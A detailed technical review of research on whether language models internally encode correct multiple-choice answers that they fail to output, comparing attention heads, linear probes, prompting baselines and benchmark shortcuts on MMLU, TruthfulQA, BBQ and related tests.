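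Selecting a head uses far less information from the labels than training a probe does. Picking one head out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no decisions, whereas a four-option probe on a model of this size fits more than 16,000 numbers. A probe might also learn part of the task from the labels, but a selected head can't, because its query and key matrices were fixed during the model's own training. If the head ranks the options well, the model has computed that ranking. Still, accuracy measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points, so the best score among a thousand heads will be partly luck. The reported results avoid this selection bias because they come from separate test questions.

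A synthetic task can replace the labelled benchmark questions. An item might ask which option corresponds to "optimal" and list that word among three random ones, so a program can generate both the question and the answer. LLaMA 2 7B answered poorly on this task, but its best heads were nearly perfect. Two heads in layer 14, numbers 20 and 24, stayed accurate with as many as 24 options, where the model's own letter answers were worse than guessing. The same two heads were among the best on all four real benchmarks. But two of the five best heads on the synthetic task did well only there, which is not surprising, since finding a repeated word requires no factual knowledge.

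The third method, HeadScore, uses no labels at all. It multiplies two quantities:

HeadScore = (average attention from the last token to all the options' line breaks) × (share of questions on which the head's top option is not the one it picks most often)

A head that puts 60 percent of its attention on the line breaks and picks its favourite option on 30 percent of questions gets a HeadScore of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A head that always attends to the last option gets zero. In LLaMA 2 7B, ranking heads by HeadScore placed the four most reliable ones among the top 20 on the real benchmarks. But HeadScore doesn't measure correctness, so a head that always attended to the longest option would also score well. Heads 20 and 24 roughly matched the heads selected with labels, except on HaluDialogue, the benchmark with some of the largest gains.

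### Results

Besides MMLU, the tests included CosmosQA (questions about short everyday narratives), HellaSwag (choosing how a described scene continues) and HaluDialogue (choosing the best reply in a conversation). The table gives the percentage accuracy of the model's output, then that of the selected head, when the model is given no worked examples.

| Questions | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | LLaMA 3 70B | LLaMA 3 70B Instruct |
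|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.7 → 33.6 | 60.3 → 61.0 | 75.3 → 74.5 | 78.2 → 77.9 |
| CosmosQA | 31.1 → 41.4 | 54.9 → 70.6 | 82.0 → 87.6 | 91.6 → 94.1 |
| HellaSwag | 26.5 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 60.9 | 82.5 → 82.1 | 86.8 → 86.3 |
| HaluDialogue | 21.1 → 37.1 | 46.6 → 52.3 | 44.3 → 67.8 | 68.8 → 76.7 |

LLaMA 3.1 70B, a later version, shows an even larger difference on HaluDialogue, from 18.9 to 68.7 percent. On MMLU, using the head barely improves the newer models' scores and lowers some older models' scores by several points. The original LLaMA 30B drops from 50.4 to 45.2 percent, and LLaMA 2 70B from 59.7 to 56.7. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that MMLU depends on general knowledge, while their method detects how well an option's meaning fits the question. Park and colleagues' probes also brought little improvement on most of MMLU.

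To test whether answers stay correct when the options are reordered, the researchers shuffled the four real options and measured permutation accuracy, the share of questions a method got right both before and after shuffling. Random guessing would score about 6 percent. For LLaMA 3 8B on HellaSwag, permutation accuracy rose from 15.8 percent with the output to 50.8 percent with the head, so the head's advantage there doesn't depend on a lucky order. But for LLaMA 2 70B on MMLU, using the head instead of the output lowered permutation accuracy by 9.3 points, three times the drop in ordinary accuracy. The head is therefore not always more stable than the output, even though the researchers chose the head again after shuffling.

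Individual heads have strong position biases of their own. In LLaMA 2 7B, head 20 of layer 14 favors options A and D, while head 24 favors B and C. On a question about which singer appeared in the film *A League of Their Own*, head 24 selected the correct answer, Madonna, and head 20 selected Whitney Houston.

For one model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the researchers counted recovered errors directly, so the previous section's bounds are not needed here. The first four figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is a percentage of the model's errors.

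| Questions | Both right | Only head right | Only output right | Both wrong | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.1 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 24.9 | 24.3 |
| CosmosQA | 79.3 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 47.7 |
| HellaSwag | 76.7 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 12.1 | 32.7 |
| HaluDialogue | 48.1 | 15.1 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 33.1 |

The head clearly beats the one-third baseline for guessing among the other real options only on CosmosQA. But it got wrong only 3 to 12 percent of the questions that the model had right, far fewer than a random guesser would. When exactly one of the head and the output was right, it was the head more than twice as often on CosmosQA and HaluDialogue. On HellaSwag, the two were nearly even, and the difference could be chance.

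### How weak are the baselines?

Much of the gap between a small model's output and its best head disappears when the prompt includes worked examples of the format. A single example raised the output accuracy of LLaMA 2 7B on MMLU from 26.7 to 39.1 percent, a larger improvement than switching to the best head. With five examples, the output scored 43.8 percent and the head 42.7 percent. The head kept a lead of six to eight points on the other three benchmarks.

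Instruction tuning has a similar effect. The head's 27-point gain over the output on HellaSwag came from the untuned LLaMA 3 8B. Tuning raised the output's accuracy by 34 points, to 67.4 percent, and the head's by 12, to 72.5 percent. The untuned model evidently computed a good deal about which ending fits best but failed to turn it into a letter.

Fine-tuning on a benchmark can remove the head's advantage over the model's output. When Tulchinskii and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on HaluDialogue, the output's score without worked examples rose from 21.1 to 92.3 percent, and the head's rose from 37.1 to 90.5. The head improved by 53 points, so training did much more than make the model output answers that could already be read from the head. In the smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose output beats that of LLaMA 2 7B, the head did worse than the output on several benchmarks. The researchers suspect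 that Qwen's developers had trained it heavily on multiple-choice questions.

A lettered prompt may be the wrong baseline for a small base model, and the standard that Gu and colleagues proposed allows cloze scoring for such models. Tulchinskii and colleagues compared cloze scoring with the query-key score on questions with only the four real options. Without worked examples, cloze scoring beat the query-key score on all four benchmarks, by 2 or 3 points on three of them and by 52 to 38 percent on HellaSwag. Cloze scoring uses only the model's output, so getting a better answer out of these models doesn't require access to their attention heads. The comparison doesn't show what the output lost on the lettered prompt.

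*Think, Align, Select* (Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues), a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, shows another kind of weak baseline. It tested Qwen3 14B, which normally reasons in writing before it answers, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. The model scored 15.4 percent when it had to answer at once, while its best head scored 45.0. When the model could reason first, its output scored 44.0 percent and the head 42.3. The output also caught up with the head in the 8B and 32B versions, but in LLaMA 3.1 8B the head still led by 44.6 to 36.8 percent.

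### Was the model choosing the added options?

LLaMA 3.1 70B scores 18.9 percent on HaluDialogue, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A preference for some of the letters A to D over others can't explain this, because a model that always answered A would still be right about a quarter of the time.

The questions had six options, however. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question, and Tulchinskii and colleagues adopted this format. These two options, E and F, are never correct. If the model picked at random whenever it chose one of the other four, it would have to choose E or F on about 24 percent of questions to get 18.9 percent right.

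The true share could be higher, because two of the four real options on HaluDialogue are easy to rule out. The original dataset had only two replies per question, and Ye and colleagues added two drawn at random from other questions. In one example, the user asks who is in a film. Two options name an actor, while the other two are about crime fiction and a Broadway musical. A model that only eliminated the random replies and then guessed would score 50 percent. If LLaMA 3.1 70B did this whenever it didn't choose E or F, it would have to choose E or F on 62 percent of questions to score 18.9. Alternatively, it may have favored the false reply from the original pair, which is meant to sound plausible.

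Tulchinskii and colleagues don't report how often this model's output was E or F, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Ye and colleagues found very few such answers in older models, 0.6 percent for LLaMA 2 70B on the same dialogue task. But their prompts for this task contained three worked examples, which could have taught the model to answer only A to D. Without examples, LLaMA 2 7B's score on HaluDialogue fell to 3.0 percent after correction with PriDe, a method for removing letter preferences. The researchers attribute PriDe's failures to the added options. They also found that up to 25 of the 28 heads in some middle layers of the DeepSeek-trained Qwen favoured "I don't know", although almost none did by 70 percent of the way through the network.

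The added options, E and F, are unlikely to hurt the selected head. Heads that do well with four options do nearly as well with six, and a head that tended to pick E or F would not be selected. If the model's output does choose E or F, the baseline falls while the head's score stays almost unchanged. Results for LLaMA 3 70B and LLaMA 3.1 70B on HaluDialogue are consistent with this, since their selected heads score 67.8 and 68.7 percent while their outputs are 25 points apart. Rescoring the same runs with only A to D allowed would show how much of the 50-point gap remains.

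### What happens when the heads are removed

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested whether LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B use these heads by setting to zero the output of the ten whose attention to the line breaks best predicted the right option. Accuracy fell sharply on most benchmarks, sometimes to below random guessing. For comparison, they removed ten random heads from layers 12 to 20, where the best heads also lie, and averaged the results over five draws.

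So the model needs these heads, at least as a group, to answer correctly. However, zeroing a head puts the residual stream into a state the later layers weren't trained on, and the control can't fully rule out that the best heads write larger vectors than random ones do. Still, the result is good evidence that the final answer depends on what these heads copy.

Tulchinskii and colleagues go further and propose that the model handles the question better in its middle layers and then revises the result in later ones. The ablation can't establish this, because removing heads can lower accuracy only on questions the model used to get right, and on those the later layers evidently used the heads' choice. The proposal concerns questions the model got wrong even with every head in place, such as the metals question, where a head picks mercury but the model outputs B.

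A head can also rank mercury first but copy little information about it to later layers. The query-key score compares only the options' line breaks, but the head's attention is spread over the whole prompt. If 4 percent of the attention goes to mercury, 3 percent to tin and most of the rest to the first token, the head ranks the options correctly but copies very little about either. The later layers then receive no clear choice that they could discard. To show that they did discard one, a researcher would have to take the questions where the head ranks the right option first but the model answers incorrectly, check that the head's output raises the score of the right letter, and find a later component whose removal restores the right answer.

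## Could the way the gap is measured produce it?

Much of the gap comes from how researchers measure it. On knowledge questions, a model given a suitable prompt with lettered options answers about as accurately as a linear method reading its hidden states, or more accurately. The gap remains on TruthfulQA, but a classifier can find most of the right answers there without seeing the questions. Hidden states do improve predictions of which answers are wrong, but by much less than a probe's score alone suggests.

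### A weak output baseline

A prompt that the model handles badly will widen the gap even if the probe reads nothing new. A method from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, shows how large this effect can be. They give the model the question followed by one option at a time, as in cloze scoring. They save the last token's hidden state from a layer between 56 and 70 percent of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1. Fifty questions with known answers then yield a single direction, δ:

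d = h(question, right option) − average of h(question, wrong option)

δ = average of d over the fifty questions, scaled to length 1

score(option) = δ · h(question, option)

For the metals question, d would be the state after "mercury" minus the average of the states after "copper", "tin" and "zinc". On a new question, the option with the highest score counts as the answer. Subtracting the average removes what all the answers have in common. When the researchers subtracted the state for an empty answer instead, accuracy for Gemma 2 2B on ARC-Challenge fell from 66.5 to 27.6 percent, because the direction mostly reflected whether the prompt contained any answer.

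With cloze scoring as the baseline, the results look like strong evidence that the models encode correct answers they fail to output. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 48 percent with cloze scoring and 80 percent with the hidden-state direction, while Llama 3.1 8B scored about 46 and 59 percent. On TruthfulQA, Llama scored 28.7 percent with cloze scoring and 80.4 percent with the direction. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the models fail to route information about correctness to their outputs.

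But the same two models do much better on ARC-Challenge when the prompt includes the options. In tests by Park and colleagues, Qwen chose the right option on 90.9 percent of questions and Llama on 85.0 percent, though with three options instead of four. The direction reached 80 percent for Qwen and 59 percent for Llama. Having one fewer wrong option may explain part of Qwen's 11-point lead over the direction, but it is unlikely to explain all of Llama's 26-point lead.

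A gain over cloze scoring doesn't show that a model had the answer internally but failed to output it. On ARC-Challenge, a different prompt apparently got better answers from both models than the hidden-state direction did.

The direction scores each option separately, while a lettered prompt lets the model compare them, so part of the shortfall may come from this difference in input. A method with lower average accuracy can also correctly answer some questions the model gets wrong, while missing more that the model gets right. Testing whether a model has the right option available when it outputs the wrong letter requires reading the hidden states from the lettered run itself. Park and colleagues did this and found almost no gap on most knowledge sets.

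The exception is TruthfulQA, where Park and colleagues' probes beat the same models' lettered answers by about 20 points, so the gap there doesn't depend on using cloze scoring as the baseline.

### Options that give the answer away

TruthfulQA's options can let someone work out the right answer without reading the question. One question asks whether water can be turned into wine. Three of the four options say yes, and two of those add a reason, either a miracle or Jesus. If either of those two were right, the plain "yes" would be right too, but only one option can be right. This leaves the plain "yes" and the "no", and "no" stands out as the only option that disagrees with the other three.

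*Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a simple decision tree built on such tricks could in theory reach 79.6 percent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. The figure comes from labelling 256 questions by hand, and Turner later noted that a labelling error may have made it slightly too high. A working version, which used a language model to apply the two tricks, reached 66.6 percent.

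The benchmark's developers replied in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. They released a version with one right and one wrong option per question, and found that nearly all models scored better on it than on the original. The developers argue that if models had been exploiting the extra options, removing them should have lowered scores. This is a weak test, because random guessing gets 50 percent with two options and at most 20 percent with five or more. It also concerns models that answer without training on the benchmark, whereas a probe trains on it and can learn any regularity in the options that predicts the label.

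Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 83 percent on the new two-option TruthfulQA and 39 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it scored 41 percent after training but only 23 percent with prompting alone, so the model needed training on labelled examples to use much of this shortcut.

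The MMLU result also helps explain why a shortcut need not produce a gap. The models that Park and colleagues tested answer 55 to 79 percent of MMLU questions correctly, and cues that give 39 percent accuracy by themselves probably lead to many of the same answers. On TruthfulQA, the models score below 60 percent and the cues alone give about 80 percent, so a trained probe could score well above the models by using them.

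High accuracy without the question doesn't have to come from a shortcut, because many TruthfulQA options are complete sentences that repeat the question's content. A model can judge whether it's true that nothing happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake, for example, without reading the question. So the 83 percent accuracy that Chandak and colleagues report doesn't show whether their classifier tracked truth or wording.

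In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer with six features that contain no information about its subject, including its length, the number of negations and the share of hedging words. A simple classifier with these features sorted single answers into right and wrong with 68.9 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5 percent. Negation is partly a legitimate cue here, since the right response to a misconception is often "no".

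Then they reversed the cues by using a language model to write 131 new pairs on the same topics. In these pairs, the false answer was longer and contained the negation and hedging, while the true answer was a short positive statement. They trained linear classifiers on frozen representations from several models, using all of TruthfulQA, 476 random pairs, or 476 pairs selected to remove the six cues. Each figure is the percentage of new pairs in which the classifier preferred the true answer.

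| Representation | Reversed cues, trained on all pairs | Reversed cues, random 476 | Reversed cues, cleaned 476 | Natural wording, trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7 | 24.2 | 45.0 | 63.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7 | 40.4 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5 | 33.2 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 58.8 | 44.4 | 63.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 58.8 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 61.1 |
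| Six surface features only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 59.5 |

The classifier on Llama's states picked the false answer almost three times out of four, so it was responding to the wording more than the truth. Cleaning the training data helped, and the random subset shows that the smaller size of the cleaned set was not the reason. The two Qwen models did better than chance when trained on all pairs, so such classifiers pick up more than wording. But none of the classifiers in the table got more than about two thirds right, even on 131 naturally worded pairs about neutral facts, well below the 76 to 80 percent that Park and colleagues' probes reached on four-option TruthfulQA questions with Llama and Qwen.

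An average can pick up spurious features, though Armstrong and colleagues argue that, unlike a trained probe, it can't overfit to them. If right answers contain more negations than wrong ones, the average difference between their hidden states will include whatever the model uses to represent negation. In the transfer tests on TruthfulQA, a direction from ARC-Challenge improved on cloze scoring by 5 to 13 points in three small models, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself improved on it by 38 to 45. The researchers conclude that models represent factual correctness and what they call calibrated truthfulness along separate directions. But the same pattern would appear if the TruthfulQA direction mainly captured how the benchmark's writers phrased their right answers.

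### The "undetermined" option in BBQ

BBQ allows a different shortcut, because the right answer to about half of its questions is "undetermined". Park and colleagues report that Llama chose this option on only 13 to 27 percent of questions, while their knowledge probes chose it on 38 to 51 percent.

These figures show that most of the errors the probe has to correct on the age questions are definite answers to questions that the text leaves open. "Undetermined" is the correct answer to 50 percent of the questions, so a model that picks it on only 13 percent must get at least 37 percent wrong and can't score above 63 percent. Llama scored 67.6 percent on the religion questions and 59.9 percent on the age questions, so the 13 percent figure must be for the age questions. Llama got 40.1 percent of those wrong, and at least 37 of these 40.1 points, or more than nine in ten errors, were definite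 answers where "undetermined" was correct.

To correct these errors, a probe only needs to distinguish open questions from settled ones and locate the "undetermined" option. It doesn't need to identify which person the text describes. Settled questions include extra information, so they will usually be longer, and a probe trained on thousands of BBQ examples could learn to use length or a recurring phrase. Training a classifier on prompt length alone would be an easy way to test this.

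On the other hand, BBQ is designed to test whether a model recognises that a text leaves a question open. If Llama's hidden state represents this because the model has compared the text with the question, then the gap is real, because Llama has the information and fails to use it when it names a person anyway. One result suggests that the probes detect more than BBQ's format. When Park and colleagues edited Llama's states on BBQ-Age using probes trained on TruthfulQA, agreement rose by 5.7 points, even though one benchmark labels its options with numbers and the other with letters. But TruthfulQA also rewards cautious answers, such as "nothing happens", so the probes for the two benchmarks may share a direction for caution.

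### Learning the task from the labels

To check whether a probe has learned the task from its training labels, researchers usually shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. The probe should then score at chance on new questions.

When a probe trained on random labels scores above chance, the cause is often that the researchers picked the best-scoring layer. Ding and Zhang's random-label probes scored 14 to 19 points above chance on 80 questions. With so few questions, a single probe's score has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so picking the best of a few dozen layers could explain much of that excess. The same bias affects comparisons with other baselines. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) compared the best of 29 probe layers with the best of four baselines, and warns that margins within a couple of points of zero carry this bias.

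However, testing a probe with shuffled labels can't reveal whether it relies on a shortcut. Shuffling breaks the link between the word "no" and the right answer as thoroughly as it breaks the link between truth and the right answer. A TruthfulQA probe that relied entirely on negation would therefore pass the test, scoring well with real labels and at chance with shuffled ones. A probe that had learned to do the reasoning itself would also pass.

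The amount of training data is more informative. Fifty questions are too few to fit much scientific knowledge into a direction, so when the direction from Armstrong and colleagues picks the right option on 80 percent of new ARC-Challenge questions, the facts must come from the model. Training on a hundred questions didn't improve their results, and a logistic regression trained on the same hidden states scored within 2.1 points of the direction in every test. The objection that the probe learns the task is therefore weak for factual questions. It is stronger for probes trained on thousands of examples from a benchmark whose questions follow a few templates.

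### Would another model's hidden states do as well?

If a probe reads something specific to one model, another model's hidden states should be less useful for predicting the first model's answers. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this with open-ended questions in *Masked by Consensus*. They recorded hidden states at the end of each question, before the model answered, and trained probes to predict whether the answer would be right. To predict Llama's success, for example, they trained one probe on Llama's own states and others on the states of Qwen, Gemma and an embedding model, which produces vectors for comparing texts.

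On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. Such a probe could therefore be detecting mostly how hard a question is for models in general. Any capable model can represent that a question is obscure, and most models get obscure questions wrong. Among the three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, an average pair was both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones.

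The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because one model's success there always means the other's failure, and a probe could learn to reverse the signal. On three factual benchmarks, each model's own states now had a significant advantage, which closed about 5 percent of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC. With Qwen3 32B added to the comparison, the advantage was at most 0.034 in AUROC averaged over layers, and up to 0.081 at the best layer. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage, and on the MATH benchmark the models' own states did slightly worse than those of other models.

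The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret. If Gemma's states contain a signal that Gemma will succeed, that signal reduces the accuracy of a probe that uses those states to predict Llama's success, because Gemma's success means Llama's failure on the selected questions. Some of Llama's advantage may come from this lower accuracy. Either way, at least one of the two models has states containing information about its own success beyond the question's difficulty.

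Question difficulty is less of a concern for a probe that picks among options. Information about how hard the metals question is doesn't help a probe choose mercury over tin, provided that right answers are spread evenly over the letters. But the right option might be easy for any model to identify, perhaps because of its wording. A probe on a second model of similar accuracy would test for this. If it corrected Llama's errors as often as a probe on Llama's own states did, the recovered answers would be weak evidence about what Llama in particular had computed. A more capable second model would be a poor choice, since its probe might correct those errors using information that Llama never learned.

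Instead of using a second model, Kazei compared probes with text classifiers, which use only the question's words, length, subject and expected difficulty. On a new set of 784 open-ended questions, the probe on Qwen3 1.7B predicted correctness 2.4 points better than the best text classifier, which is within the noise. On two other sets, the probe on Llama 3.2 3B led by 21 to 25 points, which is 5.7 times Qwen's lead on PopQA and 2.2 times its lead on TriviaQA. When Kazei trained the Llama probe on one set and tested it on another, it kept about 81 percent of its margin over always predicting the more common outcome. How much a probe improves on text alone therefore depends on the model, so results from one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for others.

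### Restating the model's confidence

A linear probe on a late layer can reproduce the model's own letter scores. If we treat the final rescaling as fixed, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, so a knowledge probe can copy the scores by setting its rows W to the four letters' rows of the output matrix. Its four constants b can correct a fixed preference for some letters. In the metals example, B beat C by half a point. A probe that copied the scores and subtracted 1 from B would answer C. This would count as recovering the error, although the probe added only one number, learned from the labels, to the information already in the output.

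A fair comparison therefore requires fitting the same constants to the output scores on the same training questions. Villuri and colleagues did this for yes-or-no answers by moving the cutoff, which removed most of the gap in their smallest model. A later section covers letter preferences.

The example also shows why random guessing is too weak a baseline for recovered errors. When the model's top choice is wrong, its second choice is likely to be right more often than a random pick from the remaining options, because the scores still contain information. If a probe recovers half of the errors on four-option questions, it beats the one third expected from guessing by about 17 percentage points. But if the model's second choice is right 45 percent of the time, the probe beats that by only 5 points.

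In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of how confidence affects the gap. They tested two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), two-option science questions (SciQ) and true-or-false statements (CREAK). The last column averages the output and probe probabilities, using a weight they chose on separate questions.

| Questions | GPT-2 XL output | GPT-2 XL probe | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe | GPT-J combined |
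|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues found that the probes were better calibrated than the outputs, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often the answers were right. In many disagreements, which they call confabulation, the output was confidently wrong while the probe had little confidence either way. In others, which they call heterogeneity, the output and the probe did well on different questions, which is why combining them helped on SciQ. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common only on CREAK. They call these "deception", following earlier work, but explicitly don't attribute intentions to the models.

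If the probe gives the right option 52 percent and the wrong one 48, it recovers the model's error, but it would be odd to say that the model held the right answer and failed to output it. Calibration alone doesn't explain a recovery. Lowering a model's confidence uniformly shrinks the gaps between its options without changing their order, so some other difference between the probe and the output must have ranked the right option first.

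Training the output on the labels removed much of the probe's advantage. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on question-answer pairs, its output outscored the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so it may have added new knowledge as well as making existing knowledge easier to express.

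### What hidden states add to the output

In a more demanding comparison from October 2026, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, asked how much hidden states add once a predictor already has everything available from outside the network. They used about 1,750 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity and predicted whether the model's chosen letter was wrong. Their output-based predictor combined five kinds of information:

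- the chosen letter
- surface features, such as the length of the options
- the text of the chosen option
- the scores of the four letters, with the consistency of repeated answers
- the question with all its options

They trained a separate classifier on each kind and another to combine the results. Then they added a classifier trained on the hidden state at the answer letter, 70 percent of the way through the network. The figures are AUROCs.

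| Model | Output-based predictor | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with its full response | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The gains are real, with confidence intervals well above zero, but Qwen's is only 0.029, far smaller than the 0.829 would suggest on its own. Llama's gain shrank by a third when the output-based predictor also received the explanation that Llama wrote with its letter. Leaving out the letter scores and repeated answers increased the gain from hidden states but made the combined prediction worse, so the larger gain only reflected a poorer baseline.

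The comparison can also understate what hidden states contain. When a small neural network replaced the linear classifier, Qwen's gain fell to 0.0045, which is indistinguishable from zero. The linear classifier had evidently found information that the network missed, so a small gain from one probe doesn't rule out a larger gain from another.

Li and colleagues measured error detection, which is easier than recovering the correct answer when there are more than two options. A detector that flags B as wrong on the metals question still leaves copper, mercury and zinc to choose from. We therefore can't convert a gain of 0.03 or 0.06 in detection into a number of recovered answers.

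The overlap with confidence also appears in ordinary text. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) reports on probes trained to predict how badly a model would do on each next token. Across 14 models, controlling for the probability of the model's top choice and the length of the hidden state vector removed an average of 60.3 percent of the probes' correlation with the model's error. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Shuffled labels and untrained probes gave correlations near zero, so the probing procedure did not produce the remaining correlation.

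In Carmichael's tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had almost no signal left after these controls, while Kazei found the strongest signal in Llama 3.2 3B. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Carmichael predicted the error on single tokens and controlled for confidence, whereas Kazei predicted whether whole answers were correct and controlled for the text of the question. A probe's value beyond the output therefore has to be measured separately for each task.

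### What a convincing recovery claim needs

A researcher who wants to show that a model had the right option available but output another would need several controls together:

1. Compare the probe with the best output the model can give, using several lettered prompts, worked examples, and letter constants fitted on the probe's own training questions.
2. Train a classifier on the options alone, with the same split, and report recovered errors separately for the questions that this classifier gets wrong.
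3. Repeat the procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of layer.
4. Train the same probe on another model of similar accuracy, and compare the two on questions where the models' answers differ.
5. Count both the errors that the probe corrects and the right answers that it loses, state how confident it was, and compare its corrections with the output's second choice.
6. Test the probe on material from outside its training benchmark.

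The last check matters even for probes that pass the others. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier results on truthfulness probes held up only partly, and that generalising to statements generated by language models remained difficult.

Even without all of these controls, Park and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues got compatible results with different methods. Park and colleagues trained probes on the same lettered run that produced the model's answer, and gained at most 3.4 points on knowledge questions. Armstrong and colleagues used a single direction to score each option separately. On ARC-Challenge, this found fewer right answers than the same two models gave to Park and colleagues' lettered prompts. Neither result gives much reason to think that models regularly retrieve facts in a form that a linear method could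 read and then lose them.

Both studies also find a large gap on TruthfulQA, although Armstrong and colleagues measured theirs only against cloze scoring. On this benchmark, a classifier given only the answer options can pick most of the correct ones. Researchers could repeat the experiment with lettered options on the 476 pairs that Namjoo and colleagues cleaned, and on their pairs with reversed cues, to measure how much of the roughly 20-point gap remains when the wording no longer favors the correct option.

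## Did the model find the answer before it replied?

On most factual multiple-choice questions, a model that outputs the wrong letter probably never found the right answer. On arithmetic questions, it usually hasn't finished the calculation when it replies. The main evidence that models store facts they fail to output comes from open-ended questions about obscure subjects, and only part of that evidence applies to multiple choice.

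### What a missing answer predicts

If a model never found the answer, a probe at any layer or token should be little more accurate than the model's output. The probe might still gain a few points from the wording of the options or by correcting the model's bias toward certain answer letters. Park and colleagues found near-zero gaps between probe and output accuracy on most knowledge sets, which fits this prediction.

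A linear probe can fail even when the hidden state contains the answer, because the model may store it in a form the probe can't read. For example, a hidden state might have two features, each either +1 or −1, where the right option is C if they have the same sign and B if they differ. The state determines the answer, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. A later layer could work out the answer by multiplying the two features.

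The information may also be at another token. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to use the hidden states of a model's unfinished written reasoning to predict which option it would eventually choose. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance at any layer or position. Probes succeeded when they pooled the states of all tokens so far and learned which ones to weight most heavily.

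Park and colleagues used only the hidden state at the last prompt token, so they could have missed an answer that was present at the line break after "mercury" but not at that last token. However, the attention heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues selected do use the states at such line breaks, and they also gave newer models almost no improvement on MMLU.

### Right answers that models never generate

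Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For one question and one method of scoring answers, they compute

K = share of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher

External knowledge is the K of a method that uses only the model's token probabilities. Internal knowledge is the K of a method that can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method has a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

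The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if it was missing. To score each answer internally, they used a linear probe on the model's hidden state after the question and that answer. They compared the probe with three external scores, which were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability of the word "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct.

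One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows some of Gemma's scores.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
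| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs, and the probe scores the right answer higher in all eight. But it gives its top answer less than a 50% chance of being right, and it scores Volvo only slightly above BMW Group. K measures only the order of the scores, so it can be perfect even when the differences between them are very small.

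The probe had the highest average K for every model and type of question. Its advantage over the best external method was 57 percent for Gemma, 48 percent for Mistral and 14 percent for Llama, or 40 percent on average. These percentages are relative to the external method's K, so a 40 percent advantage would raise a K of 0.5 to 0.7. In a smaller test with 200 sampled answers per question, the advantage for Qwen3 32B was 12.5 percent.

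The true gap could be larger or smaller than the one Gekhman and colleagues report. They call their results a lower bound because a better internal method might find more. But their definition also requires the internal method to beat every external method, and they tried only three. A better prompt for checking answers could shrink the gap.

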